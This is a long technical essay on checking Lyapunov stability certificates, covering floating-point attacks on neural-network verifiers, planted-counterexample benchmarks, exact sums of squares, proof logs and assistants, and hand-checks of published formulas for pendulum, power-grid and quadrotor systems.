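In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard attacked ordinary trained image classifiers. They adjusted an image's brightness until MIPVerify only just approved the network's behaviour around it. They then looked for a nearby image on the edge of misclassification and changed it by tiny random amounts. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network, and found a misclassified image in 82 of 320 cases.

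CROWN, an earlier relative of α,β-CROWN, was harder to mislead. Its bounds are loose, so it didn't approve any of the 32 borderline images that Jia and Rinard tested. But they misled it with a network built for the purpose. In exact arithmetic one unit of that network never switches on, but rounding errors in the running code switch it on.

These attacks exploit two different faults. MIPVerify was wrong about the mathematical function that Zombori and colleagues' network represents. CROWN's claim was right about the function but wrong about the program that computed it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) says bound-propagation methods correctly bound the exact value, but a particular computer may produce a different one. Slides by the car-parts maker Continental (2026) give the example of adding 1 to 2⁵³ twice, which gives 2⁵³ in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, while adding the two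 1s first gives 2⁵³ + 2. A verifier that adds in the second order can compute a range that excludes the result of the first. The slides describe two new verifiers that allow for any order.

The second fault matters less for a Lyapunov certificate than for a classifier. The robot does not have to compute V, so a proof about the exact function is enough. The controller does run on a real computer, but its rounding errors usually act like a small disturbance. If they change the pendulum's torque by at most 0.0000001, the strict V still decreases at every state farther than about 0.000002 from the equilibrium. This argument needs a bound on the rounding errors, which can be large, as in Zombori and colleagues' network.

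A more serious problem arises when the verifier's approval is wrong about the exact function. Wei and colleagues compute V as F(x) − F(0), where F is a network. If F is slightly above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, so a V close to |x|² can't be distinguished from zero within about 0.0003 of the equilibrium. Excluding a larger ball around the equilibrium avoids this particular error.

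Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights like those Zombori and colleagues used. But a program that trains until the verifier approves will stop even if the approval is wrong. If the verifier has a bug, training may trigger it by accident.

### Planting counterexamples to test verifiers

Bugs in a verifier can produce false proofs even without an attack. These proofs are hard to notice because often no other program finds a counterexample. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting the usual searches for counterexamples. This gave them 206 problems in which any proof must be false.

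| Verifier | False proofs |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting network units | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input region | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting network units | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 |

The zeros are only weak evidence that those verifiers are sound. All the verifiers left most of the problems undecided within 100 seconds, and the last two couldn't run on 20 of them.

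α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they share a library that computes bounds. Some of the networks had a layer that averages values inside a moving window. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and returned wrong bounds without a warning when it didn't. The library's developers have fixed this, but the cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Lyapunov networks rarely average values this way. They do need other unusual code, for slopes and products, and most of Wei and colleagues' attempts to check dV/dt with α,β-CROWN ended in errors.

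In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems correctly and had one failure, either a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94 such failures. α,β-CROWN's failure was on a version of SoundnessBench that the tool's own team proposed. Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers describe as "vibe-coded" (largely written by AI), solved 3,108 problems with no recorded failures.

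Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything on the Lyapunov problems. They agreed on all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 violations. Their agreement is useful evidence that the results are correct, but the organisers usually have no independent way of knowing the right answer. They detect a false proof when another program finds a valid counterexample.

The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could return a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample refutes a proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network. A counterexample that falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 still earns full points but doesn't refute another program's proof.

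### Sums of squares that don't quite add up

Sum-of-squares programs have a similar weakness. The solver satisfies the equations that connect V to the squares only approximately, and Abate and colleagues call such methods numerically unsound for this reason. Consider again the system

dx1/dt = −x1 + 4x2

dx2/dt = −x1 − x2³,

for which V = x1² + c·x2² works only if c is exactly 4. Suppose the solver returns 4.00000001. Then

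−dV/dt = 2x1² + 0.00000002·x1·x2 + 8.00000002·x2⁴,

which is negative at some states within about 0.0000000025 of the equilibrium. No engineer would care about an error this small, but V does rise at those states, so it isn't a Lyapunov function.

The repair is to replace the solver's decimals with exact fractions. For the linear part of the pendulum, a solver might return 0.1000000003 and 0.0049999998 as entries of the matrix Q. Rounding them to 1/10 and 1/200 gives

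0.1·x1² + 0.01·x1·x2 + 0.1·x2² = (1/10)·(x1 + x2/20)² + (399/4000)·x2².

Anyone can expand the right-hand side and confirm that it equals the left, so accepting this identity doesn't require trusting the solver that helped find it.

Helfried Peyrl and Pablo Parrilo turned this idea into a general method in 2008. Their program rounds the entries of Q to fractions and adjusts them so that the equations hold exactly. If the total change is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of Q, the adjusted Q is still positive semidefinite and the proof is exact. The guarantee fails when that eigenvalue is zero, as it is when c = 4. Rounding 4.00000001 to 4 happens to work, but in harder cases someone has to find the exact relations between the coefficients first.

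### Rechecking a proof log

An exact sum of squares may be hard to find, but it is easy to check. A verifier that splits its problem into cases can allow a similar check by logging its steps, so that a much smaller program can check the log without repeating the search.

Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and colleagues added such logs to Marabou in 2022. The network F(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − x from the previous section shows how they work. To prove that F is at least 0.5 everywhere, suppose that it is below 0.5 at some x. If the unit is on, F equals 1, which contradicts the assumption. If the unit is off, then x ≤ −1 and F equals −x, so −x < 0.5. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < −0.5, which is impossible.

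The log records the split into cases and, for each case, which inequalities to combine. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each combination gives a contradiction. It can do this arithmetic with exact fractions, so rounding errors in Marabou's search don't matter. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Isac and colleagues found that producing logs almost always succeeded and added little to the running time.

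The checker could have bugs too. Remi Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote one in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved in Imandra that their checker works correctly. Users still have to trust Imandra and the translation of the network and the property into inequalities.

Marabou's logs cover piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks, so they can't prove conditions that contain tanh or sines. The competition's Lyapunov problems use only ReLU units, so they are a natural place to try such logs. For other systems, a log could list each box dReal discards and the reason for discarding it. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) reports that dReal could already produce proofs for a theorem prover to check. The checker would need reliable bounds on sines and tanh, and the log could be very long for a system with many variables.

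Most verifiers don't produce logs, and Zhou and colleagues note that the methods for producing them are tied to particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require a proof with every claim that a property holds.

### Proof assistants

A log shows that V meets the conditions, but someone still has to show that the conditions imply stability. A proof assistant can check both steps. It accepts a theorem only if a small core program can derive it from basic rules.

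KeYmaera X is a proof assistant for systems that follow differential equations. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) derives Lyapunov's method within its logic and applies it to a rigid body spinning freely in space. Let x1, x2 and x3 be the rates of rotation about its three main axes, and let I1, I2 and I3 be its moments of inertia, largest first. The proof uses

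V = ½·[ (I1 − I2)/I3 · x2² + (I1 − I3)/I2 · x3² ],

for which dV/dt is exactly zero. V is zero when the body spins only about the first axis and positive otherwise, so a body that starts close to such a spin stays close to it.

In this example, the spins about the first axis form an infinite line. The standard rules for proving that a set is stable require the set to be bounded, so the proof needs a more general rule. Someone checking only the formula and its derivative would not notice that the boundedness assumption fails.

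KeYmaera X's core has only about 1,700 lines of code, and Brandon Bohrer and colleagues have proved the underlying logic sound in both Isabelle and Coq. But KeYmaera X relies on an outside program, such as Mathematica, to decide questions about real numbers, so users have to trust that program too. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) shows that the logic can prove every safety property of a certain kind that survives small perturbations. Safety here means avoiding unsafe states, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a proof of every true stability claim.

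In 2017, Cyril Cohen and Damien Rouhling used Coq to prove LaSalle's invariance principle, the missing step for the pendulum's energy function. *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) combines exact sums of squares with formal proofs in the proof assistant Minlog. It expresses the positivity of V as a rule that gives a positive lower bound on V at any given distance or more from the equilibrium. For V = x1² + x2², the bound is 2^(−2p−1) whenever |x1| + |x2| is at least 2^(−p). The rule works for every p, so it doesn't exclude a ball around the equilibrium.

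Lean can also check such results, as in Liu and Fitzsimmons's 2026 proof for their two-variable cubic system with its exact coefficients. A reader has to trust Lean's core and confirm that the definitions in the Lean file, such as the one for asymptotic stability, are correct. All the examples here are formulas or polynomial systems, and a formal stability proof for a large network controller would be much harder.

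### Should people audit V or the checker?

If a small program can check the proof, people can spend their time on what it can't check. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose such a division in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Each guarantee would have a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that supplies a proof others can audit. For a controller, the world model is the set of equations, and the specification says which starting states must lead back to the equilibrium. People would then audit the equations, the specification and the checker without having to understand the Lyapunov function V.

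Few people could tell by reading Ahmadi and Parrilo's nine-term polynomial of degree 8 that it is always positive. If a solver that uses ordinary rounding approves it, a reader has to trust the solver. A network with thousands of weights would deserve more trust than the polynomial if an exact checker had accepted a complete log for it.

The pendulum's energy function is different, because a reader can check without a program that −0.2·x2² is never positive. Formulas can also make automated checking easier, since an exact sum of squares for a small system may fit on one line, while the log for a network may list millions of boxes. This advantage comes from the shorter proof and doesn't depend on whether anyone finds V meaningful.

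A readable V can also help people check the assumptions. A proof assistant would accept Zou and colleagues' pendulum equations and prove a true theorem about a hanging pendulum, but an engineer who relied on the paper's mistaken description of the angle would think the theorem covered an upright one. A reader who recognised V as the energy, with its minimum at the bottom of the swing, might catch the mistake.

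Checking the assumptions is harder when the equations are learned. In the competition's Lyapunov problems, the world model is a ReLU network trained to imitate a quadrotor's motion. No one can check that network by reading it, and a proof about it applies to the quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the network's predictions and the quadrotor's actual motion.

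## Published formulas checked by hand

When a paper prints a formula for V beside the equations of its system, a reader can differentiate V, multiply by the equations and check the sign of the result. Mitrai and Tang, Fu and colleagues, and Zou and colleagues all print enough to do this. Most of their formulas pass the check, one fails, and several prove something slightly different from what the papers state.

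### A ratio that has to be exact

For Mitrai and Tang's main test system, dx1/dt = −x1 + 4x2 and dx2/dt = −x1 − x2³, the function V = x1² + c·x2² works only if c is exactly 4. For any c,

dV/dt = −2x1² + (8 − 2c)·x1·x2 − 2c·x2⁴.

With c = 4 the middle term vanishes, and because V also grows without limit, the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable. The search that found this V used a single simulated path starting 0.66 from the origin, but the algebra covers every starting state.

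The search returned invalid functions when it had too few samples or too short a path, or when it minimised only the formula's length. In a minute or two, a reader can use the same line to see why each one fails.

| Formula returned | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| (3x1 + x2)(2x1 + x2) | V is negative between the lines x2 = −2x1 and x2 = −3x1 |
| x1² + 2x2 | V is negative when x1 = 0 and x2 is below zero |
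| x1² + 3x2² | 2·x1·x2 remains, and V rises at states up to 0.33 from the origin |
| x1² + 4.12x2² | −0.24·x1·x2 remains, and V rises at states up to 0.03 from the origin |
| x1² + 3.97x2² | 0.06·x1·x2 remains, and V rises at states up to 0.0075 from the origin |

The distances come from fixing x2 and maximizing dV/dt over x1. With c = 3.97, the maximum is at x1 = 0.015·x2 and equals 0.00045·x2² − 7.94·x2⁴, which is positive when 0 < |x2| < 0.0075. A verifier that excludes a ball of radius 0.01 would therefore accept 3.97 and reject 4.12, and one that excludes a ball of radius 0.05 would accept both.

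A verifier that finds the fault returns a state where V rises. Checking by hand gives the equation 8 − 2c = 0, so the correct value is c = 4. The equation also covers the other valid answers in the paper, such as 1.25x1² + 5x2², because only the ratio of the coefficients matters.

Another repair keeps 3.97 and adds a small cross term. For V = x1² − 0.1·x1·x2 + 3.97x2²,

dV/dt = −1.9x1² + 0.16·x1·x2 − 0.4x2² + 0.1·x1·x2³ − 7.94x2⁴.

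The new term −0.4x2² outweighs the leftover product near the origin, and dV/dt is negative at every nonzero state with x2 between −10 and 10. This V tolerates small errors in its coefficients, but it no longer decreases everywhere, because x1·x2³ dominates when x2 is very large.

Mitrai and Tang's other system is dx1/dt = x2 − x1³ and dx2/dt = −x1 − x2³. They found V = x1² + x2², for which dV/dt = −2x1⁴ − 2x2⁴. This V is useful because the linear part of the system only moves the state around a circle, so linearization can't show whether the equilibrium is stable.

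Mitrai and Tang also report that V falls at a relative rate of at least 0.0097, which is incorrect. By the formula, dV/dt lies between −2V² and −V², so the relative rate approaches zero as the system settles. On their simulated path, V starts at 0.0445 and is between 0.008 and 0.014 after 50 units of time. The reported rate depends on when the simulation stopped, and a longer simulation would have given a smaller rate.

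### Three terms in place of eight

Fu and colleagues compare some of their formulas with ones from the control literature. One of the systems is

dx1/dt = x2

dx2/dt = −x1 + x1³/3 − x2.

The system is a mass on a spring that weakens as it stretches, with friction. At x1 = ±√3 the spring stops pulling, which gives two more equilibria. The published V is a quartic with eight terms. Fu and colleagues found V = x1² + x1·x2 + x2², and they state that both functions are valid on the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 2.2.

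For the three-term V,

dV/dt = −V + (x1²/3)·(x1² + 2·x1·x2).

Where the last bracket is negative or zero, dV/dt is clearly negative. Where it is positive, x1²/3 is at most 2.2/3 on the disc, so

dV/dt ≤ −(4/15)·x1² + (7/15)·x1·x2 − x2².

The right-hand side is negative at every nonzero state, because (7/15)² is less than 4·(4/15). The claim about the disc is therefore correct.

A path can still leave the disc, so guaranteeing return requires a sublevel set of V that lies inside it. V is at least (x1² + x2²)/2, with equality when x2 = −x1. The largest sublevel set that fits in the disc is therefore V ≤ 1.1, which covers 58% of the disc's area.

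More algebra gives a much larger set. Expanding both sides confirms that

V² = x1³·(x1 + 2x2) + x2²·(2x1² + (x1 + x2)²),

and substituting this into dV/dt gives

dV/dt = −V·(1 − V/3) − x2²·(2x1² + (x1 + x2)²)/3.

This is negative whenever V is between 0 and 3, so the system returns from every state with V below 3. No larger sublevel set would work, because V equals 3 at the other two equilibria.

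Differentiating the eight-term V produces 24 products, which combine into 12 terms whose sum has no obvious sign. Numerical evaluation suggests that V decreases on its sublevel sets up to about 14.2. The system also has a physical energy, x1²/2 − x1⁴/12 + x2²/2, which falls at the rate x2². By LaSalle's principle, every state between the two outer equilibria with energy below 0.75 converges to the origin.

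| Function | Level | Area of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Three terms, using only the disc | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Energy | 0.75 | 5.7 |
| Eight terms (numerical estimate) | 14.2 | 9.4 |
| Three terms, using the identity above | 3 | 10.9 |

The three-term V certifies a slightly larger area than the published eight-term function, and its proof fits on one line. Neither certified set contains the other. The eight-term set covers almost the whole disc, while the set V < 3 misses two slivers that make up about 1.5% of the disc. The energy is the easiest of the three functions to interpret, but it certifies the smallest area, about half that of the three-term V.

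Fu and colleagues' other comparison uses the system

dx1/dt = −6x1 + 2x2

dx2/dt = 2x1 − 6x2 − 2x2³.

The published V is the sum of the squares of the two right-hand sides, and theirs is x1⁴ + x2⁴. For the new one,

dV/dt = −24x1⁴ + 8·x1·x2·(x1² + x2²) − 24x2⁴ − 8x2⁶.

Since x1·x2 is at most half of x1² + x2², the mixed term is at most 4(x1² + x2²)², which is at most 8(x1⁴ + x2⁴). So dV/dt ≤ −16V − 8x2⁶, and the system is globally stable. Taking V = x1² + x2² also works and gives dV/dt ≤ −8V. All three functions prove the same global result, so finding a function different from the published one is weak evidence that anyone learned something new about the system.

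### Functions that are zero in the wrong places

Zou and colleagues' most ambitious result concerns two connected power generators with energy losses in the line between them. No formula for V was known for such systems. Cui and Zhang (2021), in *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability*, had therefore trained a neural V and used it to penalise a learning controller for actions that broke Lyapunov's conditions. In their case study the penalty produced a stabilising controller, though a penalty during training doesn't prove stability. Zou and colleagues found the formula

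V = ω1² + ω2² + (ω2 − sin δ1 + sin δ2)²,

where ω1 and ω2 are the generators' deviations from normal speed and δ1 and δ2 are their angles. (The main text prints ω1² twice where the appendix has ω1² + ω2². The printed version would be zero at many more states.)

They state that this V is valid on a four-dimensional box, with angles between −0.75 and 0.75 and speeds between −2 and 2. But V is zero whenever both speeds are zero and the angles are equal, for example at δ1 = δ2 = 0.5, so it is not positive on the box.

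The repair lies in how Zou and colleagues define the angles. They measure each one from the average of the two, so the angles always add to zero. Equal angles must then both be zero, and V is positive at every other state the system can reach. The system really has three variables. Setting δ1 = δ and δ2 = −δ gives

V = ω1² + ω2² + (ω2 − 2 sin δ)².

With s = sin δ and c = cos δ, the paper's constants give

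dV/dt = −2ω1² − (4 − 2c)·ω2² − 2c·ω1·ω2 + 2(c + s)·ω1·s + 4(1 + s)·ω2·s − 4(c + s)·s².

For any given angle, this is a quadratic expression in ω1, ω2 and s. The standard determinant test shows that it is negative at every nonzero state with that angle if

(c + s)·(32 − 16c − 4s − 2c² + 6·c·s) − 8(1 + s)² > 0.

The problem now depends on one angle, and a person can plot the left-hand side. It equals 6 at δ = 0 and falls to 0.14 at δ = −0.75, so V decreases throughout the stated range. Zou and colleagues' solver took 621 seconds to verify this. The margin is small, since the expression is already negative at δ = −0.76, where V rises when ω1 is 0.054 and ω2 is −0.183.

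As usual, the box is larger than the set of guaranteed starting states. V is at least 0.929 everywhere on the edge of the angle range, so the system returns from states with V below 0.92. When both speeds start at zero, this covers angles up to about 0.5.

Zou and colleagues report two functions for this system. The other has −ω1 in place of ω2 inside the bracket. Both generators have the same constants, so the two functions are the same certificate with the generator labels swapped.

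A formula in the paper's appendix has a more serious fault. For the system

dx1/dt = −8·x1·x2² − 10x2⁴

dx2/dt = −8x2³ + 3x2² − 8x2

dx3/dt = −x3,

the table gives V = x1⁸·x2²·x3² + x2². This is zero wherever x2 is zero, and no hidden relation between the variables rescues it. The search gives no credit to formulas that omit a variable, but this one passes that test because all three variables appear in it.

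The equations show that a repair can achieve only part of what the paper wants. When x2 is zero, x1 doesn't move. Every state (x1, 0, 0) is therefore an equilibrium, and the system can't be asymptotically stable at the origin. The plain sum of squares x1² + x2² + x3² does prove that paths starting near the origin stay near it. For this V,

dV/dt = −(4·x1·x2 + 2.5x2³)² + 6.25x2⁶ − 16x2⁴ + 6x2³ − 16x2² − 2x3²,

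which is never positive when x2 is between −1 and 1, the range that Zou and colleagues used.

### What the solver must have checked

Zou and colleagues state that dReal checked two strict conditions outside a small ball: V had to exceed a small positive margin, and dV/dt had to be below minus that margin. Their three-variable example with sines can't have passed such a check. The system is

dx1/dt = x2

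dx2/dt = −h(x1) − x2 − h(x3)

dx3/dt = x2 − x3,

where h(x) = sin x · cos x. Their V equals sin² x1 + x2² + sin² x3. Its slopes in the x1 and x3 directions are 2h(x1) and 2h(x3), so the products with x2 cancel and leave

dV/dt = −2x2² − x3·sin(2x3).

The variable x1 no longer appears in dV/dt, so dV/dt is exactly zero at the state (1, 0, 0), far outside any small ball. A solver searching for states where dV/dt is at least minus the margin should report this one.

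The same problem occurs with the pendulum, the three-generator system without losses, the quadrotor and a nine-variable system, so it affects at least five of the eleven formulas in the paper's main table. The positivity condition has a similar problem in both power systems, because V is zero when the speeds are zero and the angles are all equal. Yet Zou and colleagues report that every formula passed.

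The solver probably looked for states where dV/dt is above a small positive number, and these five systems have none. That would also fit the reported times, which were 1 or 2 milliseconds for four of the five, since a solver can rule out a positive value of −2x2² − x3·sin(2x3) almost immediately. For the power systems, the check must also have used the relation between the angles or allowed V to be zero.

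The weaker check still supports most of what the paper concludes. If dV/dt is never positive, the equilibrium is stable, and LaSalle's principle can establish convergence. In the three-variable example, a path that keeps x2 and x3 at zero must also keep h(x1) at zero, which within the box requires x1 = 0. Zou and colleagues make this argument for several of their systems. In this example, it applies to starting states with V below 0.99, since larger sublevel sets reach the edge of the box, where x1 is 1.5. The convergence result therefore holds for these states, but the paper describes the solver's check incorrectly.

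For the quadrotor, V is the sum of the squares of three angles and three rotation rates (x2, x4 and x6). Zou and colleagues give dV/dt as −2.5x2² − 10x4² − 0.8x6². Recalculating it shows that the correct value is twice that, but the missing factor of 2 doesn't affect the sign.

The calculation also shows that the proof depends on the quadrotor having equal moments of inertia about two of its axes. Rotations about different axes influence one another, which adds a multiple of x2·x4·x6 to dV/dt, and the equal moments make that multiple zero. They also cancel the effect of the spinning rotors at any speed. Checking the system with a solver for one set of numbers wouldn't show that a less symmetrical quadrotor would need a new proof.

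### What a reader can check in a neural V

A neural V can have one property that is easier to check than it is for many formulas. Let φ be a network that returns a list of numbers, and define

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)|² + 0.01·|x|².

V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else for any choice of weights, so a reader can confirm this without looking at them. In 2018, Spencer Richards, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause guaranteed the same property by restricting the weights so that |φ(x)|² is zero only at the origin. By contrast, the positivity of Ahmadi and Parrilo's nine-term polynomial depends on the third decimal place of its coefficients.

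The design doesn't help with the other condition. If J(x) is the table of φ's slopes, then

dV/dt = 2(φ(x) − φ(0)) · J(x)f(x) + 0.02·x·f(x).

The first product is a dot product, which is negative when its two vectors are more than 90 degrees apart. Both vectors change direction with the state, and you can't tell from the formula where the product is negative. Even the simplest case, where φ is always zero and V is 0.01·|x|², can fail. For the pendulum, this V increases at the state (0.5, 0.1).

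Mitrai and Tang describe a related method from Tang's other work. It also makes V a sum of squares, but builds it from smooth functions called kernels. If the samples are dense enough, the decrease condition holds approximately between them as well, which gives some information about those points but does not prove the condition there.

A designer can build in the decrease condition only with some control over the equations. Suppose a network N sets the torque on the pendulum through the rule k(x) = −x2·N(x)². With the energy as V,

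dV/dt = −0.2·x2² − 2·x2²·N(x)²,

which is never positive for any weights. A person can check this closed loop on one line even if N has a million weights, because the only fact about N that matters is that its square is never negative. The drawback is that the controller can only brake. It could not swing the pendulum upright, for example, because that requires adding energy.

### Where hand checking stops

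The number of variables is not the main obstacle. Zou and colleagues' six-variable polynomial system consists of three pairs of variables with weak links between them, and their V is the sum of the six squares. Multiplying out dV/dt gives 15 products. Six are squares, six cancel in pairs, and three come from the links:

dV/dt = −2V − 0.2·(x1·x5² + x3·x1² − x6·x2²).

Let r be the distance from the origin, so V = r². The bracket can't exceed r³ in size, so V decreases whenever r is below 10, which means V below 100. Zou and colleagues used numerical tests to put the limit at 500. A page of calculus confirms their figure by showing that the largest possible value of the bracket is (4/9)·r³, so V decreases whenever it is below 506.25.

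Their ten-variable system can be checked the same way. Four products remain after cancellation, and V decreases up to about 491, compared with their reported 400. These checks are short because V suits the equations so well.

Without that fit, the work grows quickly. The ten-variable system has 24 terms on its right-hand sides, and taking V as the sum of squares gives one product for each. A general quadratic V would give 240 products, and a general quartic 6,840, which would take 19 hours at ten seconds per product. Computer algebra could do the multiplication instantly, but deciding the sign of the resulting long polynomial would still need a sum-of-squares program or another verifier.

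Two variables can be enough to defeat a reader. Fu and colleagues' opening example is the system

dx1/dt = −7x1 − x2²·e^(x1 + x2)

dx2/dt = −6·x1²·x2³ + 5·x2·e^(x2)·sin x1,

with the candidate

V = 90x1² + x2²·(75e^(2·x1) + 36e^(x1) + 20).

V is clearly positive away from the origin. Hand calculation also works very close to the origin, where the largest terms of dV/dt are

−1260x1² − 172·x1·x2² − 186x2⁴.

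This is negative at every nonzero state because 172² is much less than 4·1260·186, so a small enough excluded ball would do no harm here. The usual quadratic function couldn't show this because the system's linear part leaves x2 unchanged.

Farther out, a reader can hardly tell from the formula whether V falls. Fu and colleagues plot paths in the set where V is at most 225. At the state (−0.125, −0.95), V is about 101. The movement of x1 raises V at a rate of 63.3 and the movement of x2 lowers it at a rate of 64.8, so V falls at a rate of only 1.5. If the last coefficient in V were 17 instead of 20, V would still be positive and would look just as plausible, but it would rise at this state.

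## Engineering cases: what a formula has told people about a system

A proof can verify that a system is stable without giving insight into why it is stable or which change would make it unstable. One test of insight is whether a person who has studied the Lyapunov function V can predict what happens when an inertia or a gain changes. *Synchronization and Transient Stability in Power Networks and Non-Uniform Kuramoto Oscillators* (2009) criticized methods for power networks on this point, for giving no explicit and concise conditions that relate synchronization to the network's state, parameters and topology.

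### A power network without losses

The best case for formulas comes from power grids. Each generator i has an angle δi, measured from the average of all the generators, and a frequency deviation ωi from the nominal value. If the lines have no resistance, the deviation changes according to

Mi·dωi/dt = pi − Di·ωi − ui(ωi) − Σj Bij·sin(δi − δj),

where Mi is the generator's inertia, pi the surplus of power at its location, Di its damping and Bij the strength of the line to generator j. The controller ui withdraws power when the frequency is high and adds it when the frequency is low.

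Suppose first that every pi is zero. Engineers have long used the energy

V = ½·Σ Mi·ωi² + Σ Bij·(1 − cos(δi − δj)),

with the second sum taken over the lines. The first part is the kinetic energy of the generators and the second is energy stored in the lines. In dV/dt the sines cancel, as they do for the pendulum, which leaves

dV/dt = −Σ ωi·(Di·ωi + ui(ωi)).

The inertias and line strengths have cancelled out, so no choice of them can make V rise in this model. The proof fails only if a controller pushes the frequency away from normal more strongly than damping pulls it back.

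When the pi are not zero, the grid settles at some common deviation ω*, and the same calculation gives

dV/dt = −Σ (ωi − ω*)·[Di·(ωi − ω*) + ui(ωi) − ui(ω*)].

This is never positive if each ui increases with frequency. Since ω* shifts with the load, an engineer can't design for one value of it, but an increasing controller works for all of them.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, used this rule to design neural controllers. They built each controller from ReLU units so that its output must increase with frequency and pass through zero, then used reinforcement learning to choose the weights. The stability argument holds for any weights that training produces, so nobody has to verify the finished network. In simulations, these controllers outperformed the usual linear ones, while reinforcement learning without the restriction could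 produce unstable controllers.

Cui and colleagues state their theorem for too many starting states. They include every state in which connected generators differ in angle by less than a quarter turn, however fast the generators are moving. But the angle difference between two identical generators obeys the equation of a damped pendulum. If one generator starts fast enough, it gains a whole turn on the other, just as a pendulum with enough speed swings over the top. The rule for controllers still holds, but the set of starting states should have been a sublevel set.

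Zou and colleagues ran their search on a network of three generators and recovered this energy function in three of five trials. They note that it matches the known one. So the case is good evidence that a formula can give insight, but much weaker evidence that a search can give people insight they didn't already have.

### Losses, and an energy function that does not exist

Real lines have resistance, which adds the term −Gij·cos(δi − δj) to the right-hand side of each generator's equation. The cosine stays the same when the two generators swap places, so resistance pushes both ends of the line the same way. An ideal line has only a sine term, which changes sign under the swap, so it pushes its two ends in opposite directions, like a stretched spring. Energy that depends only on the difference between the two angles can produce only opposite pushes, so it can't account for the resistance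 terms. *Distributed Stability Conditions for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Nonlinear Bus Dynamics* (2019) calls these terms non-conservative, which means that the total work they do depends on the path the angles took.

Chiang (1989), in *Study of the existence of energy functions for power systems with losses*, proved that networks of several generators with losses have no general energy function, but that one does exist on a bounded region if the losses are small. A strict V makes the second result plausible. Cui and colleagues add a small cross term to the energy, much like the one that made the pendulum's V strict. This makes dV/dt negative by some margin at every state but the equilibrium, so it stays negative when a weak enough loss term is added.

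Chiang concluded that any general method for constructing such a function must include a step that checks whether one exists. This practical insight came from a proof that a formula does not exist.

Engineers mostly work around the gap with "numerical energy functions", which approximate the work done by the losses. *Approaching the Transient Stability Boundary of a Power System* (2021) does this for a standard test network with 39 buses (connection points) by assuming that the angles move in a straight line. Its method still worked with losses, though with some fluctuation, but the energy function was rigorous only without losses. Vu and Turitsyn (2017), in *Synchronization stability of lossy and uncertain power grids*, noted that nobody had proposed an analytical energy function for grids with losses, although real grids normally have them. *Compositional Data-Driven Small-Signal Stability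 Assessment of Power Systems via Output Differential Passivity* (2026) still relies on the approximation.

A condition derived from a system's energy is sometimes useful even where the derivation no longer holds. *Equilibrium-Independent Passivity of Power Systems* (2023) shows that the energy stored in a lossless network is convex exactly when a certain matrix is positive semidefinite. The matrix generalizes the "synchronizing torque", which pulls generators back into step. The convexity condition no longer applies when the network has losses, but engineers can still check the matrix, and simulations of a 9-bus network supported doing so.

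Against this background, the formula that Zou and colleagues found for two generators with losses looks like a breakthrough. It is less of one than it seems, because their two generators are identical. Resistance pushes both equally, so the push drops out of their relative motion. With φ for the difference in angle and v for the difference in speed, their equations reduce to

dφ/dt = v

dv/dt = −v − sin φ,

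which is the damped pendulum again. The losses affect only the sum of the two speeds, and that sum returns to zero once φ does.

When both speeds start at zero, the pendulum's energy therefore guarantees return for any φ below π, which means individual angles up to 1.57. The discovered formula guaranteed about 0.5. With three generators, this argument generally fails because the pushes differ from one generator to another and no longer cancel. The discovered formula shows none of this, and Zou and colleagues use it only to certify stability.

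### The quadrotor and a condition it doesn't need

The quadrotor example goes back to Bouabdallah, Murrieri and Siegwart, in *Design and Control of an Indoor Micro Quadrotor*, who used a formula to design the controller. Let x1, x3 and x5 be the roll, pitch and yaw angles and x2, x4 and x6 their rates of change. They started from

V = ½·(x1² + x2² + x3² + x4² + x5² + x6²)

and calculated dV/dt before choosing any controller. The roll torque appears there multiplied by x2, next to the unwanted product x1·x2. They chose a torque that cancels this product and leaves a negative multiple of x2², then did the same for pitch and yaw. On a test rig that held the vehicle in place but let it rotate, the controller worked well, especially for yaw.

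The factor ½ explains the missing factor of 2 in Zou and colleagues' dV/dt, which is correct for half the sum of squares.

Bouabdallah and colleagues also used V to choose safe starting states. Their height controller divides by the cosines of roll and pitch, so the vehicle must never tilt by 90 degrees. They require V to start below π/2, but a stationary vehicle tilted by 1.6 radians, slightly more than 90 degrees, meets that requirement with V = 1.28. The limit should be π²/8, or about 1.23. The method is sound, and V is simple enough for a reader to correct the number.

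The harder question is what the formula reveals about the vehicle. A turning body has gyroscopic torques, which make rotation about one axis affect the others. With moments of inertia Ix, Iy and Iz, rotor inertia J and net rotor speed Ω, these torques add to dV/dt

x2·x4·x6·[(Iy − Iz)/Ix + (Iz − Ix)/Iy + (Ix − Iy)/Iz] + J·Ω·x2·x4·(1/Iy − 1/Ix).

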